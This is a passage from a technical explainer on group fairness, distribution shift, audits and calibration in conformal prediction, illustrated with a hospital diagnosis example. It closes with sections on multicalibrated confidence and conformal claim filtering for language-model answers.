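Prediction sets can burden a group in a similar way, by giving its members longer lists or wider intervals. In *With Malice Towards None* (2019), Romano, Barber and colleagues argue that every protected group should nonetheless have the same coverage. They used a US survey to predict people's use of medical services on a logarithmic scale, with a coverage target of 90%. A single threshold gave everyone intervals of length 2.91, which covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate thresholds gave both groups about 90% coverage, with average lengths of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

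Romano and colleagues address the objection that unequal interval lengths are themselves unfair by arguing that hiding the difference would be worse. A longer interval shows decision makers that the model's predictions are less certain for a group, which might lead them to collect more data or measure more informative features for that group. They also separate the statistical task of stating uncertainty from the policy question of what to do about it.

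*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead asks for equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome, and finds this generally incompatible with equal coverage for the groups as a whole. Another proposal is to give every group prediction sets of the same average size.

### Why equal coverage and equal size conflict

Gao, Liu and colleagues proved in May 2026 (*On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*) that groups generally can't have both equal coverage and equal average list size. Suppose patients with the disorder already get longer lists than other patients at a common threshold, and need a higher threshold to reach 95% coverage. Raising their threshold can only lengthen their lists, so equal coverage leaves the sizes unequal.

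Now suppose the hospital equalizes the sizes instead. Let λ_G be a group's average set size when its coverage is on target, and λ the new common size. If λ is between the values for two groups, one group's sets must grow and the other's must shrink. Under mild conditions on the scores, the resulting gap in coverage is at least

κ₁(λ − λ₁) + κ₂(λ₂ − λ)

where group 1 had the smaller sets and κ is the least coverage a group gains for each extra candidate in its average set. If patients with the disorder need six diagnoses on average and everyone else needs three, and κ is one percentage point for both, a common size of four produces a gap of at least three points.

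The conflict is not universal, since two groups with the same distribution of scores and set sizes can have both kinds of equality. It was also small in some of the experiments. On short biographies grouped by gender, equalizing set sizes changed coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points. On photographs grouped by age, the change was about 2 points. (Both figures are root-mean-square averages over groups.)

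### What happened when people used the sets

Equal coverage doesn't guarantee that prediction sets help each group equally. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this in preregistered randomized trials with 600 paid participants and 30,000 responses. The tasks were to identify people's occupations from photographs shown for one second, identify occupations from biographies, and recognize emotions in voice recordings. Participants received either no help or prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, made in one of three ways.

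The table shows how much two kinds of sets changed the odds of a correct answer. A value of 1.20 means the odds were 20% higher than without help.

| Task | Group shown | Single threshold | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
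| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

With equal coverage, the benefit became more unequal in all three tasks. For photographs, the ratio between the most and least helped groups rose from 1.26 to 1.51, and the largest difference in average set size between groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the unequal benefit to these differences in set size. Groups that received single-answer sets more often tended to benefit more.

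The two values of 0.91 suggest that the sets made people less accurate, but neither is significant even at the 10% level. Set size can't fully explain the unequal benefits. The third kind of set was designed for a fixed average size overall, and in the biographies task women and men received sets of almost the same size. The ratio between their benefits was still 1.34, about the same as with equal coverage.

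In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants with language models, which let them compare five ways of making prediction sets on four tasks. Groups tended to benefit more equally when their set sizes were closer, and less equally when their coverage was closer. The researchers recommend clustering the possible answers, as Ding and colleagues did, and avoiding thresholds based on demographic groups. However, clustering answers doesn't guarantee coverage for patients with a particular disorder. Equal coverage made benefits less equal in both the human trial and the language model simulations, but the size of the effect differed. In the emotion task, equal coverage helped one group 28% more than the other in the human trial and 79% more with the language model.

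These trials are good evidence that equal coverage can bring unequal benefit, but weaker evidence that a hospital should accept lower coverage for its rare group to get shorter lists. A doctor can see that a list is long, but not that the right diagnosis is missing from it. Participants also had to choose one answer every time, whereas a doctor with a list of six diagnoses can order another test.

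## When deployment differs from the calibration data, and how to check

A conformal guarantee holds only while new patients and calibration patients are exchangeable. Suppose the hospital opens a genetics clinic where 10% of patients have the inherited disorder, compared with 0.5% in the calibration data. If the prediction sets always omit the right diagnosis for patients with the disorder, they could meet the 95% target in the old population and still miss the right diagnosis for 14% of the clinic's patients.

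Statisticians classify such changes by what stays the same:

- *Covariate shift* changes only which records occur. Patients with a given record still have each diagnosis with the same probability.
- *Label shift* changes only how often each diagnosis occurs. Patients with a given diagnosis still have the same kinds of record.
- *Joint shift* changes both, along with the relation between them. A new treatment or a new scanner could cause one.

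The less the hospital can assume about the change, the more it pays in longer lists or new labelled cases.

| Assumption | What the hospital needs from the new population | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Unlabelled records | Weighted conformal prediction |
| Only group shares change | The new shares | Group-weighted conformal prediction |
| Label shift | Nothing | A separate threshold for each diagnosis |
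| Covariate shift of a kind listed in advance | Nothing | Multicalibration or its equivalent for coverage |
| Any shift up to a stated size | Nothing | A higher coverage target |
| None | Every true diagnosis, soon afterwards | Online methods |
| None, if the new population is stable | A labelled sample | A new calibration, or "audit" |

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to covariate shift by giving the calibration cases unequal weights. Let w(x) be the ratio of how common record x is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. For a new patient with record x, calibration case i gets the weight

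p_i = w(X_i) / ( w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x) )

The method assigns the new patient's weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. If all the ratios are equal, every weight is 1/(n+1) and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

To see why this works, suppose someone shuffles the 5,001 patients and asks which one is new. Under exchangeability, every patient is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each patient's chance of being new is proportional to w. If one type of record has become 20 times as common and another is as common as before, a patient with the first type is 20 times as likely to be new as a patient with the second. The weights are these probabilities, so the new patient's score is a random draw from the weighted scores, and it is at or below the threshold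 with probability at least 95%.

The method requires that every record in the new population could also have occurred in the old one, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of patient who never appeared in the old population.

### How many cases remain after weighting

At the genetics clinic, each calibration patient with the disorder has a weight of 10/0.5 = 20, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.9. The threshold now depends heavily on 25 people. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

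(w(X_1) + … + w(X_n))² / (w(X_1)² + … + w(X_n)²)

The table shows how quickly it falls for the hospital's 5,000 cases. The last column gives the lowest coverage the disorder group could have if overall coverage in the new population is 95%.

| Share with the disorder in the new population | Weight of each of the 25 patients | Effective sample size | Lowest possible coverage in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
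| 0.5% | 1 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 10% | 20 | 1,777 | 50% |
| 20% | 40 | 578 | 75% |
| 50% | 100 | about 100 | 90% |
| 100% | 200 | 25 | 95% |

Giving a rare group more weight protects it better but makes the threshold less stable. In the last row, the method is the same as setting a separate threshold from the group's 25 cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target. They resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, in 5,000 repeated trials. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version with the true ratios covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights, by almost exactly the same amount as it did for an unweighted method limited to the effective sample size and tested on unshifted data.

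But the rule of thumb can be too optimistic for a group that the model handles badly. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calculated that the variation in coverage between large calibration samples depends on where the misses fall. If misses at the genetics clinic are unrelated to the weights, the standard deviation of its coverage is about 0.5 percentage points. If they all fall on patients with the disorder, it is about 1.35 points, as if the hospital had only 260 calibration cases instead of 1,777.

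Earlier guarantees for the sample in hand used the largest weight, which is even more pessimistic. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup grows from 0.05% to 1% of the population, so its members have a weight of 21. One existing method keeps each calibration case with probability proportional to its weight, which would leave only about 5% of the cases. Pournaderi's bound instead uses the average weight among the 5% of new patients with the largest weights, which is 5.2. With 5,000 calibration cases, this gives an effective sample size of about 960, compared with about 240 when using the largest weight.

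Very uneven weights can also make additional data less helpful. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the weighted score distribution converges at the usual square-root rate only if the average squared weight is finite. In some cases where it is infinite, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

### When the hospital has to estimate the weights

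The hospital rarely knows the ratio w but can estimate it from unlabelled records. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new records from old ones. If the classifier gives a record probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1−p). In the wing-noise experiment, weights estimated with either of two classifiers gave 91.0% coverage, but one classifier, a random forest, sometimes produced much longer intervals. The data had only five input variables, which makes the ratio far easier to estimate than with a full medical record.

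If ŵ is the estimate, and both ŵ and w average 1 over the old population, the coverage lost is at most

½ · E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) quotes this bound from earlier work by Lei and Candès. The bound assumes that the hospital estimated the weights without using the calibration data. Suppose the classifier does not detect that the disorder has become more common and gives everyone a weight of 1. The bound then allows coverage at the genetics clinic to fall by 9.5 percentage points, even though the classifier is wrong about only one feature of the records.

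Many errors in the weights do less harm than the bound allows. Pournaderi showed that an error matters only to the extent that it is related to the nonconformity scores. Misjudging how many patients come from each postcode would be harmless if the model did equally well in every postcode. For patients with the disorder, errors are likely to matter, because the disorder makes common illnesses look different.

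Capping large weights, a common way to stabilize the method, affects rare groups most. If 20% of new patients have the disorder, the correct weight for patients with the disorder is 40. A cap of 20 would give the hospital a threshold suited to a population where only 11% have it.

### When only the group shares change

The weights are much simpler if the mix of groups changes but patients within each group stay the same. Bhattacharyya and Barber give the example of a study of a city's students in which some schools take part more than others. If group k makes up a share q_k of the new population and has n_k calibration cases, *group-weighted conformal prediction* gives each of those cases the weight

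q_k / n_k

and sets the threshold where the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. The hospital doesn't need to know which group a new patient belongs to. It only needs the shares, so another hospital could use the method without revealing who has the disorder. Coverage can be slightly below the target, because the method estimates the old shares from the calibration data and assigns no weight to an infinite score. But Bhattacharyya and Barber proved that the loss is far smaller than the general bound for estimated weights suggests.

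The guarantee is still an average over the new population. At the genetics clinic, each of the 25 patients with the disorder gets a weight of 0.1/25 = 0.004. Suppose their scores are all higher than everyone else's. The other patients' weights add up to 0.9, so reaching 0.95 takes another 0.05, which puts the threshold at the 13th-lowest of the 25 scores. The sets then cover everyone without the disorder but only about half of those who have it.

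Group-conditional coverage is a stronger guarantee and holds under any change in group shares, since a group's own threshold doesn't depend on how common the group is. However, it requires enough cases in every group. Group-weighted conformal prediction also works with many groups that are each too small for their own threshold.

### When some diagnoses become more common

In a flu epidemic, flu becomes more common, but patients with flu may look the same as before. This is called label shift. Among patients with any given diagnosis, the scores for that diagnosis then keep their old distribution, so if the hospital has a separate threshold for each diagnosis, those thresholds remain valid without new data.

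A hospital with a single threshold can weight its calibration cases instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method for covariate and label shift, making each weight proportional to the new frequency divided by the old one. These are the frequencies of the patient's record under covariate shift and of the diagnosis under label shift, where the hospital has to find out the new frequencies.

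Using the wrong kind of weight can make coverage worse than using no weights. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, simulated label shift with 10 and 60 classes and a 90% coverage target. Coverage in the worst class was at least 87.9% with a single unweighted threshold, but between 79.9% and 86.5% with weights designed for covariate shift. With separate thresholds for each class, it was between 88.7% and 89.2%.

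Thresholds for each diagnosis don't protect the patients with the disorder, though. These patients are a small part of those with any common illness, so the sets could miss all of them and still cover 95% of the people with that illness.

### Preparing for many possible shifts at once

A hospital can prepare for covariate shift before it happens by using the weighted equation of Gibbs and colleagues, which makes coverage right on average under a chosen weighting of patients. Averaging any quantity over the old population with weights w gives its average over the new one. If the hospital's sets satisfy the equation for every weighting in a class that includes w, then coverage in the new population is 1−α. The hospital doesn't have to know which shift in the class will occur. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*,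 describe such weights as groups with fractional membership.

The same reasoning applies to confidence numbers. If a system is multicalibrated for a class of groups, and a weighted sum of those groups approximates w, its average confidence in the new population is close to its actual accuracy there. Kim and colleagues named this property *universal adaptability* in 2022.

The remaining error grows with the weights. For the genetics clinic, w is 0.9 for everyone plus another 19.1 for patients with the disorder. If the share-weighted calibration error is at most ε both overall and in the disorder group, the gap between average confidence and accuracy at the clinic is at most

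0.9ε + 19.1ε = 20ε

With ε at 0.01, the system's average confidence could be 20 percentage points too high. An ε of 0.00025 reduces this to half a point but, as shown earlier, requires far more labelled cases than the hospital has. The property also doesn't help if the shift depends on something outside the listed groups, or if the relation between records and diagnoses changes.

### Unknown shifts of limited size

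A hospital that can't describe the shift may still be willing to assume that it is small. If no combination of record and diagnosis becomes more than B times as common, misses can become at most B times as common, so calibrating for an error rate of α/B keeps the new error rate at or below α. The hospital could instead assume a bound on the total variation distance between the two populations, because coverage cannot change by more than this distance. If the distance is at most two percentage points, calibrating for 97% coverage ensures at least 95% coverage after the shift.

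*Robust* methods of this kind work even under joint shift, but their sets are longer than necessary if the worst shift doesn't occur. The hospital also can't confirm the assumed limit with unlabelled records, since these don't show whether the relation between records and diagnoses has changed.

A limit on the whole population's shift gives a rare group little protection. Even if every patient with the disorder had a different diagnosis from before, the total variation distance would be only 0.5 percentage points. The hospital can instead apply the first kind of limit within the group. With B = 2 and a 95% target, it must calibrate for an error rate of 2.5%, which takes at least 39 patients with the disorder. It has only 25, so the best average coverage it can guarantee after such a shift is 1 − 2/26, or 92.3%.

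### Updating the threshold as diagnoses arrive

If the hospital learns each patient's true diagnosis soon after each prediction, it can keep correcting its threshold. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, raises the threshold by 0.95η after each miss and lowers it by 0.05η after each success, where η is a step size. These changes cancel out when there are 19 successes for every miss.

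The guarantee holds for any sequence of patients, even one an adversary chooses. If the threshold starts at 0, then after T patients it equals η times the number of misses minus 0.05T, or η(misses − 0.05T). With scores between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because it only falls when above 1 and only rises when below 0. With η = 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 patients is therefore within about 2.1 percentage points of 5%.

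This limits only the frequency of misses over a long run. A method could meet the target by listing every diagnosis for 19 patients and none for the 20th. A doctor also can't use the guarantee to judge how likely today's set is to contain the right diagnosis.

Ramalingam and colleagues extended the method to overlapping groups. The threshold is a sum of one term per group, as in BatchGCP, and each outcome updates the terms of all groups to which the patient belongs. With k groups and η = 1, the coverage error in a group that has had T_G patients out of T is at most of the order of

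√(kT) / T_G

For 20 groups, the exact version of this bound requires about 320 million patients to bring the error for the inherited disorder within 5 points.

The measured results were much better. On census data from 52,794 people, first from California and then from Pennsylvania, the method converged to 90% coverage faster than an earlier online method for multivalid coverage. The earlier method didn't fully converge for some of the smaller groups. The group terms stayed small throughout, and if they always did, the error would shrink in proportion to 1/T_G. Ramalingam and colleagues suspect that a much better bound holds for ordinary groups, but they haven't proved it.

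The hospital could also run the simple method on only the patients with the disorder. With η = 1, the miss rate would be within 8 points of the target after 25 patients. But a single miss would raise the threshold by 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sets would alternate between including almost nothing and almost everything. With η = 0.05, the sets would be more stable, but the miss rate after 25 patients would be guaranteed only to be within 84 points of the target.

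Misses need to be counted directly, because the average pinball loss can be low even when coverage is wrong. In an example by Ramalingam and colleagues with a 50% coverage target, the true answers' scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, while the thresholds alternate in step between 0.4 and 0.9. The average loss is lower than for any fixed threshold, yet every set misses because each threshold is 0.1 too low. Multivalid coverage rules this out because it requires the target coverage at each threshold value separately.

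### Why unlabelled records can't fix the thresholds

Diagnoses often take months to confirm, so a hospital may want to adapt its thresholds using only old labelled cases and new unlabelled records. Han and colleagues proved that this can't work in general under joint shift, no matter how much data of both kinds the hospital has.

Their construction compares two possible new populations with the same records. In the hospital example, we can suppose that 0.5% of new patients in both populations have the disorder and another 0.5% have lupus without it. No one with the disorder has lupus in the first population, but everyone with the disorder has it in the second. We can't tell from the old labelled data which population is the real one, because under joint shift the new relation between records and diagnoses can be anything.

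In the second population, half of all lupus patients have the disorder. To cover 95% of lupus patients, a method must therefore list lupus for at least 90% of those with the disorder. It can't distinguish the two populations, so it must list lupus just as often in the first, where lupus is always wrong for these patients. The same argument applies to every other equally common diagnosis. If there are 100 such diagnoses, a patient with the disorder gets a list of at least 90 diagnoses on average.

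More unlabelled records would only show more precisely which patients arrive. Unlike the impossibility result for pointwise coverage, this one also applies when the same records recur, and a modest number of new labels can overcome it. It doesn't rule out methods that assume covariate shift, label shift or some other link between the two populations.

Some methods use unlabelled data without such an assumption. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) note that the system can score every candidate answer for a new case, so the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They use this to choose calibration weights that minimize a bound on the average coverage gap across all targets from 0% to 100%. Even if the average gap is only one point, the gap at the 95% target could be about 14 points. They also found that using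 the scores of randomly drawn answers in place of the lowest and highest scores works well, but the true scores don't always lie between these.

### Overall coverage under real shifts

Han and colleagues also measured coverage under six shifts, with a 90% target. The first three shifts involve recognizing actions from the movements of a person's joints, and the other three involve classifying images. The researchers set the thresholds on data from before the shift, using either one threshold for all classes or a separate one for each class.

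| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage, single threshold | Worst class, single threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, single and separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 and 4.7 |
| New camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 4.2 and 5.2 |
| New sensor and dataset | 5 | 50.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Noise added to photographs | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 and 3.6 |
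| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 and 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 and 13.9 |

The move from clip art to photographs is the clearest example of a hidden failure, since overall coverage was well above the target while one class had only 19.2%. The seven weakest classes averaged 81.5%, so the other six of those seven must have averaged about 92%. An auditor who didn't check each class separately could have missed the problem.

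Separate thresholds improved coverage for the worst class in every row, but for sketches, average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, even though the sets almost tripled in size. Han and colleagues note that one cannot tell in advance from the old thresholds alone whether separate thresholds will help.

### The labelled audit

The solution is to label some cases from the new population. Han and colleagues call this an *audit*, and it uses the binomial tolerance limit from earlier, with the permitted risk δ divided among K classes:

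1. For each class, it collects m labelled cases from the new population and sorts their scores.
2. It sets the risk for that class at δ/(2K).
3. If (1−α)^m is larger than this risk, there are too few cases and the threshold is infinite.
4. Otherwise, it picks the lowest-ranked score for which the probability of falling short of 1−α coverage is at most δ/(2K).

With probability at least 1−δ, every class then has coverage of at least 1−α, whatever the shift. With 10 classes, a 95% target and 95% confidence, the risk per class is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A finite threshold therefore requires

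m ≥ ln 0.0025 / ln 0.95 = 116.8

or 117 labels per class, compared with 72 when there is only one class. The requirement grows slowly with the number of classes, reaching 176 labels each for 200 diagnoses. (The factor of 2 reserves half of the risk for showing that thresholds aren't too high. Without it, a single class would need 59 labels, as before, and 10 classes would need 104 each.)

Finding these cases can take much more work. If a diagnosis accounts for 0.5% of patients, the hospital must label about 23,400 random patients to expect 117 with that diagnosis, and about 27,000 to be 95% sure of finding that many. Han and colleagues' general formula, which also covers the risk of finding too few cases in any class, gives 52,400.

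A group is easier to check when the records already show who belongs to it. The hospital can select patients with the disorder from the new records and confirm 117 diagnoses, but it can't select patients with lupus this way, because it doesn't know who has lupus until it has made the diagnosis. Selecting the patients the model flags as possibly having lupus would leave out the cases the model misses.

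The minimum number of labels that gives a finite threshold is too few to produce short lists. With 117 cases, the threshold is the largest score, and average coverage is 99.2%. To keep coverage less than η above the target in every class, the audit needs on the order of ln(K/δ)/η² labels per class. Han and colleagues proved that, for a fixed confidence level, no method that sets each class's threshold from a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate.

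They tested the audit on the data with new people, using 60 classes and a 90% target. In this setting, the audit's thresholds first become finite at 74 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate thresholds set on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large. Ordinary thresholds also did poorly when labels were scarce. With 19 new labels per class, their coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for the old thresholds, and they needed about 42 labels per class to catch up.

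### Testing a coverage claim

Sometimes the hospital only wants to know whether a vendor's existing sets keep their promise. It can draw patients at random from the current population, confirm their diagnoses and count how many sets contain the right one. If k out of n sets do, the coverage that the data support with confidence 1−δ is the value c for which

P(Binomial(n, c) ≥ k) = δ

If all 20 sets in a test contain the right diagnosis, c is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. A system with 86% coverage would get all 20 right about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't establish 95% coverage. Establishing 95% would take 59 correct sets out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

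Small tests also often fail to expose a false claim. Suppose a vendor claims 95% coverage and an auditor checks 25 patients. If the claim is true, four or more misses occur only 3.4% of the time, so the auditor could treat four or more as evidence against the vendor. But if true coverage were 85%, the vendor would still pass 47% of the time, with three or fewer misses.

An auditor who tests several groups has to divide δ by the number of groups, even if they overlap. Suppose 20 out of 20 prediction sets are right in each of ten groups. The auditor can then claim only 77% coverage per group, with 95% confidence that all ten claims are true. To claim 95% coverage in every group, the auditor would need 104 patients per group without a miss.

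The same problem can make a system that meets its guarantee appear to fail. Han and colleagues checked their audited thresholds on held-out cases, and an audit passed only if measured coverage was above 90% in all 60 classes. With 149 labels per class, only 78% of audits passed, although the theory guarantees that true coverage is at least 90% in every class for at least 95% of audits. With 60 classes, chance alone often pushes measured coverage below 90% in at least one.

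Auditors must also choose the groups before looking at the test results. As in the search for unrecorded groups, some groups will look bad by chance, so an auditor who picks the worst ones needs fresh cases to confirm the failures. Similarly, a vendor who drops the groups with poor results and reports only the rest makes the system look better than it is.

The cases used to set a threshold also cannot be used to test it. If the hospital sets the threshold for patients with the disorder at the largest of its 25 scores, the sets will contain the right diagnosis for all 25 of those patients, regardless of how well the sets perform on the next patient.

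## Attaching group guarantees to a language model's answers

So far the hospital's model has chosen from a list of diagnoses. A language model writes free text, so nobody can list all its possible answers and keep the plausible ones. The earlier methods still apply if a separate program scores each answer.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to answer doctors' written questions about patients. The hospital has 5,000 past questions with graded answers. Each question is about a different patient, and 25 of those patients have the inherited disorder.

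### Choosing the event, the score, the labels and the groups

The hospital first has to define success. A short answer is either right or wrong, but a long response makes many claims. Suppose every response makes ten claims and one of them is false. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with answers about images, limits the expected share of false claims, so these responses would meet a limit of 10%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead require that, with the target probability, every claim in a response is correct, so all of these responses would count as failures.

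The score measures how confident the model is. One common method asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". Another generates several responses to the same question and counts how often a claim reappears. If the score does a poor job of separating true claims from false ones, the system has to remove nearly all of them or treat them as uncertain.

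The labels mark which answers were correct. They can come from specialists, stored reference answers, software tests or another language model. The groups can be defined by the topic, the language, the person described or the way the model reasoned, as long as the system can identify them when it answers.

### Multicalibrated confidence for topics

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) brought multicalibration to language models. They point out that a system calibrated overall could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Prompts don't come with recorded attributes, so the researchers created groups by clustering prompts with similar meanings and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics.

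The original correction loop tended to overfit, so they changed it to correct everyone in a group above or below some confidence value, instead of those at a single level. This gives each correction more data. The new loop also fits a curve instead of adding a constant. It stops when the error on held-out data stops falling or the next set of cases is too small. Because of this size limit, the loop might never correct a group as rare as the patients with the disorder.

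The table shows the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for some topics in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each figure is an average over several language models.

| Topic | Uncorrected | One correction for all topics | Original loop | Improved loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| Medicine | 25 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 16 | 24 | 15 |
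| Religion | 30 | 18 | 28 | 25 |
| Miscellaneous | 16 | 19 | 14 | 17 |

The improved loop helped greatly in law and medicine, but a single correction did better in religion. Across all six datasets, the original loop had a higher overall squared error than a single correction that ignored groups. This agrees with Hansen and colleagues' finding that the loop needs careful tuning.

Detommaso and colleagues' definition also weights a group's mean squared gap by the group's share. To limit the gap to 5 percentage points for the disorder, the hospital would need a tolerance of 0.05² × 0.005 = 0.0000125.

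### Confidence in generated code

Software is a convenient test case because a computer can grade it. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests. They grouped programs by language, length and complexity, and took the average probability of the model's output as its initial confidence. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so they used three models with downloadable weights.

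For one model, the root-mean-square gap for Rust programs was 75 points. Platt scaling, which ignores groups, reduced it to 50 points, and multicalibration reduced it to 19. For Python, Platt scaling reduced the gap from 25 points to 23, and multicalibration reduced it to 16. Of the three kinds of group compared, programming language helped most and complexity least.

The study has 171,420 graded programs, but far fewer independent cases. Each of the three models wrote ten programs for each of 5,714 problems, and 2,952 of those problems are translations of the same 164 Python exercises into 18 languages. The Rust result comes from a benchmark with 1,707 problems in 40 languages, or about 43 per language before the researchers split them into training, validation and test data. The improvement for Rust is large, but the remaining 19-point gap is a rough estimate.

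### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Errors within a topic can cancel out. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from MMLU questions on computer security. After a correction for topics, answers with confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, so the system seemed well calibrated.

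However, the model had written out its reasoning before each answer, and in some cases it had seriously considered several answers. In those cases, its accuracy was 50.0% and its average confidence was 75.6%. For the other 53 answers, accuracy was 90.6% and average confidence was 76.4%. Judging from the percentages, the first group had 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 17 points either way. That is too little to explain the gap, but a few of the combinations of 39 topics and ten reasoning features would look bad by chance.

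The main experiment gives stronger evidence. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and two that ask for short factual answers (TriviaQA and PopQA). In a separate call, it judged whether each answer was true, which gave the initial confidence. A second language model then read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These asked whether the reasoning:

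- expressed uncertainty
- claimed certainty
- admitted a guess or a gap in knowledge
- treated several answers as plausible
- eliminated an answer for a stated reason
- corrected an earlier claim
- checked a step independently
- found a problem with the question
- gave a firm answer despite unresolved doubts
- left a contradiction unresolved

The researchers ran the correction loop with topic groups, with reasoning groups and with both. The table shows the Brier error (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) on held-out questions.

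| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from topic groups to both | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Simpler features also helped. When the researchers replaced the ten questions with the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however", the combined correction had an error of 0.148 on MMLU-Pro. This preserved more than half of the improvement from 0.163 to 0.139 seen with the ten questions.

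The method only requires that features of the written reasoning predict errors, whether or not that reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also keep the scores out of the model's training, so training doesn't reward the model for changing its reasoning to influence them.

### Lower error without better-calibrated topics

Adding reasoning groups made confidence more accurate overall, but calibration within topics stayed about the same. On PopQA, the root-mean-square gap in the worst topic was 30 points with topic groups alone and 31 with both kinds. Much of this gap may be noise. The smallest topics had about 40 test answers, and if their confidence values were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated system would show a gap of about 20 points. We therefore can't determine from this test whether confidence is right in a small topic.

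Reasoning groups also can't replace topic groups. With reasoning groups alone, the gap in PopQA's worst topic was 44 points.

Adding groups can increase the overall error. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can help the loop only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss, but meeting this condition doesn't ensure an improvement. In one of their examples, three equally common kinds of answer have true accuracies of 100%, 0% and 60%, and stated confidences of 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only listed group contains the first two kinds, the loop corrects both perfectly and leaves the third at 20%. If we add a group containing all answers, the largest available correction raises the first and third kinds to 80%. All three kinds are then at 80%, their errors partly cancel, and the loop stops within its tolerance. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.24,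 compared with 0.05 without the added group.

A test on unsafe responses had mixed results. The model reasoned about whether stored responses were safe, and the labels came from human judgments. With five extra questions about safety reasoning, the combined correction reduced the Brier error from 0.107 to 0.102 but increased the worst topic's mean squared gap from 0.068 to 0.106.

### Removing doubtful claims

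Mohri and Hashimoto's method makes a long response more reliable by deleting some of its claims. For the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. A language model splits each of the 5,000 calibration responses into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. A grader marks each claim true or false.
3. Each response's nonconformity score is the highest confidence of any of its false claims. If the false claims have confidences of 80% and 60%, the score is 0.80. A response without false claims gets the lowest possible score.
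4. The threshold is the 4,751st-lowest of these scores, as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new response, the system keeps only the claims whose confidence is above the threshold and joins them into a text.

The new response's nonconformity score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%, by the usual ranking argument. In that case, every false claim in the response has confidence at or below the threshold, so the filter removes them all. An empty response counts as correct, so the system can always meet the target by abstaining.

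Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of errors. The filter raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of correct responses from around 75% to around 90%.

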